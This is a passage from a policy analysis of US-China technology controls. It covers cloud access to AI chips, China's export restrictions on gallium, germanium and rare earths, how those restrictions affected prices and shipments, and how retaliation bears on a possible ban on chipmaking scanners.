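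Control over cloud access is most useful for setting conditions. A government could let a Chinese company rent chips for medical research, limit the size of its cluster, require records of large training runs, and end the arrangement if the company broke the terms. The November rule makes little use of this ability. BIS has not published the factors it will use to judge applications, so customers do not know which conditions they must meet.

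Cloud records are also a good source of information on companies that rent computing power, but not on those with their own data centres. Inspectors checking compliance with an international agreement would first need a count of all chips, and could then use cloud records to learn who was using some of them.

Cutting off cloud access works quickly, but it denies a target only the computing power it rents. It would have little effect on DeepSeek, which, Jacobs reports, bought a large supply of Nvidia chips before the latest bans and trains its models in China. It also would not stop a company from running a model it has already copied to computers at home.

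The rented share also matters less as China's own production grows. Epoch AI considers it possible, on optimistic assumptions, that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year by 2030. At that rate, Huawei could replace a million rented H100 equivalents in a month or less.

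## Gallium, rare earths and retaliation

The United States and its allies control the supply of scanners, advanced memory and the best AI chips, and they restrict sales to China. China controls the supply of several minerals. It produces 99% of the world's newly refined gallium and processes about 90% of its rare earths. Between 2023 and 2025 it restricted exports of both, largely in response to American chip controls and tariffs.

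### What the minerals do

AI processors are mostly silicon, so gallium matters more for the parts around them. Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make lasers, radio chips and power electronics. Some of these lasers send data between servers through optical cables. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey fact sheet, reports that integrated circuits, including those for high-performance computers and weapons, account for 73% of American gallium use.

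Germanium goes into the glass of optical fibres, which carry data within and between data centres. Some chipmakers also use a gas that contains germanium, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026).

Rare earths are 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets. Hard drives, cooling fans and the motors that position wafers in a scanner contain such magnets. Dysprosium and terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, help magnets keep their strength when hot. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching machines with a compound of yttrium, another rare earth, to protect them from plasma.

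### Why China does most of the refining

Akimitsu shows that China's share of rare earths and graphite rises from reserves to mining to processing. China has 52% of rare-earth reserves, mines 69% of the ore and does 90% of the processing. For graphite, the shares are 32%, 78% and 93%. China has hardly any cobalt ore but refines 79% of the world's cobalt.

Rare-earth mining is still fairly concentrated, but large deposits outside China have barely been mined. According to figures in Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), Brazil has a quarter of world reserves but produced only about 0.5% of the ore mined in 2025.

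Gallium has no ore of its own. It occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at about 50 parts per million, and refiners can recover it while processing bauxite into alumina. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites a study that puts the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production.

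The main obstacle to new gallium production outside China is price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016, after cheaper Chinese metal appeared. China made about 900 tonnes in 2025 and has capacity for 1,600, so it could undercut any new competitor. The market is also small, with a year of world production worth about $520 million at the average American import price of $580 a kilogram. Few investors would build a plant for that market without a guaranteed price.

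### From licences to a truce

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | China requires licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | It bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | It requires licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium |
| October 2025 | It announces controls on five more rare earths and on some goods made abroad |
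| November 2025 | It suspends the October controls and the US ban for about a year |
| November 2026 | It extends both suspensions into January 2027 |

Luck and Gray conclude in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* that China's export controls have developed mostly in direct and swift response to American ones. China's December 2024 ban came in the same month as the US controls on high-bandwidth memory, and its April 2025 controls followed President Trump's worldwide tariffs.

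The October 2025 controls went further. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods containing Chinese rare earths between foreign countries, a requirement similar to the US foreign direct product rule. ASML was preparing for disruption. In a statement that Geopolitechs reproduced, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the measure affected the whole world and was "not proportional retaliation", and called it a "global supply chain power grab".

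 In the same statement, which Geopolitechs reproduced, he called it a "global supply chain power grab".

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a one-year truce. China then paused the October controls, and on 9 November it suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US until 27 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025). A year later, China separately extended the pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027 and the suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

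China kept some of its export restrictions in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), says exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military. The US government said in November 2025 that new general licences would effectively end the April controls on rare earths. But Johnston (2026), in *Yttrium*, found that those controls were still in force that December and that only selected exporters were getting general licences.

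### Prices and shipments

The ban on exports to the United States affected gallium and germanium very differently:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US imports of gallium metal (tonnes) | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Average US import price of gallium ($ per kg) | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| US imports of germanium metal (tonnes) | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| US imports of germanium dioxide (tonnes of germanium) | 14 | 11 | 17 |
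| European price of germanium metal ($ per kg) | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, although China's export ban was in force for most of the year. Even before the ban, China directly supplied only 18% of American imports, less than Canada or Japan. Since Canada produces no new gallium and Japan very little, much of the metal they sold probably came from China or scrap. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the ban caused shortages and led some American companies to redirect shipments through third countries.

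The licensing system had raised prices before the ban. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) says the Chinese price rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. Exporters had to name a committed end user, which made it hard to rebuild stocks outside China.

China cut germanium supplies to almost everyone. Its exports of the metal fell by nearly 80%, from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two thirds. Total American germanium imports fell by only a quarter because imports of germanium dioxide rose, though Tolcin thinks buyers were probably stocking up before possible tariffs on Canada. Exports did not recover quickly after China lifted the ban. Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026) puts Chinese exports of wrought germanium in December 2025 at 69% below the year before.

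The rare-earth controls seem to have split the market in two. Dysprosium oxide exported from China averaged $239 a kilogram in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). In Europe, dysprosium reached $1,100 a kilogram in February 2026, according to SunSirs' *Supply Tightens for Heavy Rare Earths, Boosting Industry Pricing Power*. The dates differ, and the products may too, but a gap this large suggests that buyers outside China were short of supplies.

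Shipments did not stop altogether, and American imports of heavy rare earths rose from 74 to about 100 tonnes in 2025. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) reports that Chinese licensing also delayed deliveries to other countries. These sources describe shortages and delays, but no chip plant that had to close. A guest on ChinaTalk said in October 2025 that chipmakers use rare earths in small quantities, so enforcement might work differently for them than for heavy users.

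### Storing gallium and storing scanners

American companies that use gallium held about 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks at that year's rate of use, 19 tonnes a year. If a substitute took three years, they would need 57 tonnes until then, which would cost $33 million at the 2025 import price.

Brown told ChinaTalk that an immersion scanner costs $60 million to $80 million. Three years of American gallium therefore costs about half as much as one scanner. China's scanner imports at the 2024–25 rate would cost $16 billion to $22 billion over three years.

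But the gallium would be gone after three years, while nearly all the scanners could still be working with maintenance. Recycling can recover some used gallium, but American recyclers recover it only from factory scrap. They also recover germanium from old military lenses. Worldwide, recyclers collect less than 5% of old rare-earth magnets.

A stockpile of gallium metal also would not replace imported gallium arsenide wafers unless someone outside China could make enough of them. The United States imported about 110 tonnes of these wafers in 2025. Gallium makes up just under half the weight of gallium arsenide, so the wafers contained up to 53 tonnes of gallium, far more than American companies reported using as metal.

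Substitutes for Chinese gallium should be fairly easy to develop, and companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. Yet China still accounted for 99% of production more than two years after it began requiring export licences. Plants outside China have an estimated 111 tonnes of unused capacity, nearly six times American consumption, but some have been idle for a decade.

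Heavy rare earths will probably take longer. A new mine at a known deposit takes four to five years to build, and Akimitsu expects the refinery to take even longer. At least five companies were developing processing in the United States in 2025, but none had sustained commercial production. The US government has lent $150 million for a separation plant in California and approved $465 million for a producer in Brazil.

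Manufacturers can stretch their supplies in the meantime. Akimitsu cites a US government estimate that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43%. A stockpile would then last about 1.75 times as long. Replacing the magnets is much harder, because the rare-earth-free alternative has about a tenth of the magnetic strength.

### Did the controls force concessions?

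Bloomberg writes that China's mineral controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs is more cautious, saying that the controls may have helped bring American officials into negotiations in early May and that China possibly gained leverage by retaliating despite Trump's warnings.

The best evidence that mineral controls can weaken chip controls is the 2025 deal in which Washington lifted its restrictions on chip design software. In the Busan agreement, the United States also reduced tariffs in return for easier access to minerals, according to *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw* (Sharma, 2025).

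It is hard to say how much of this was due to the mineral restrictions. The tariffs were also expensive for American importers, so Washington had other reasons to compromise. The memory controls of December 2024 stayed in place, and in November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to AI chips during the truce. China threatened countermeasures but days later extended the suspension of its mineral ban.

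Which mineral China restricted seems to have mattered. China controls a larger share of gallium than of rare earths, yet its gallium ban produced no obvious concession in the four months before the rare-earth controls began. China's large share of gallium gave it less leverage while buyers could still get the metal elsewhere.

Chinese officials may expect their leverage over rare earths to last longer. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said he could accept a short extension of the truce because the United States could not end its dependence in two months, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026) (*The US and China extend their trade truce to 2027*).

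### Allowing for retaliation

The main benefit of a ban on immersion scanners would come in the 2030s, but China could retaliate immediately, and some American companies might run short of minerals within months. A government that cannot tolerate those early shortages may drop the ban before it has much effect.

Stockpiling would help, but the government cannot know in advance which product China will withhold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that China had chosen niche metals to hurt particular strategic industries without disrupting the wider economy. It expected further restrictions on materials such as graphite and rare earths, and China imposed the rare-earth controls within two months. A useful reserve would have to include many minerals, as well as magnets and other finished parts.

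Retaliation can also discourage allies from joining a restriction. The Netherlands and Japan have often limited their toolmakers' business in China discreetly, trying to minimise Chinese retaliation, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. A public American law such as the MATCH Act makes it harder for them to act discreetly.

Brown proposes restricting scanners gradually over the long term. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he thinks this may be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis. This seems plausible, because no single step would do enough immediate damage to prompt a dramatic response. But China has retaliated against controls that would take years to have their full effect, and Chinese buyers would know from a published schedule when to stockpile.

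The delay would also let China import more scanners. If sales fell from 90 a year to 60, then 30, then none, China would receive 90 more than under an immediate ban, or about a quarter of what it has imported so far. If the United States and its allies waited three years for new mineral refineries before restricting sales at all, China could import 270 scanners.
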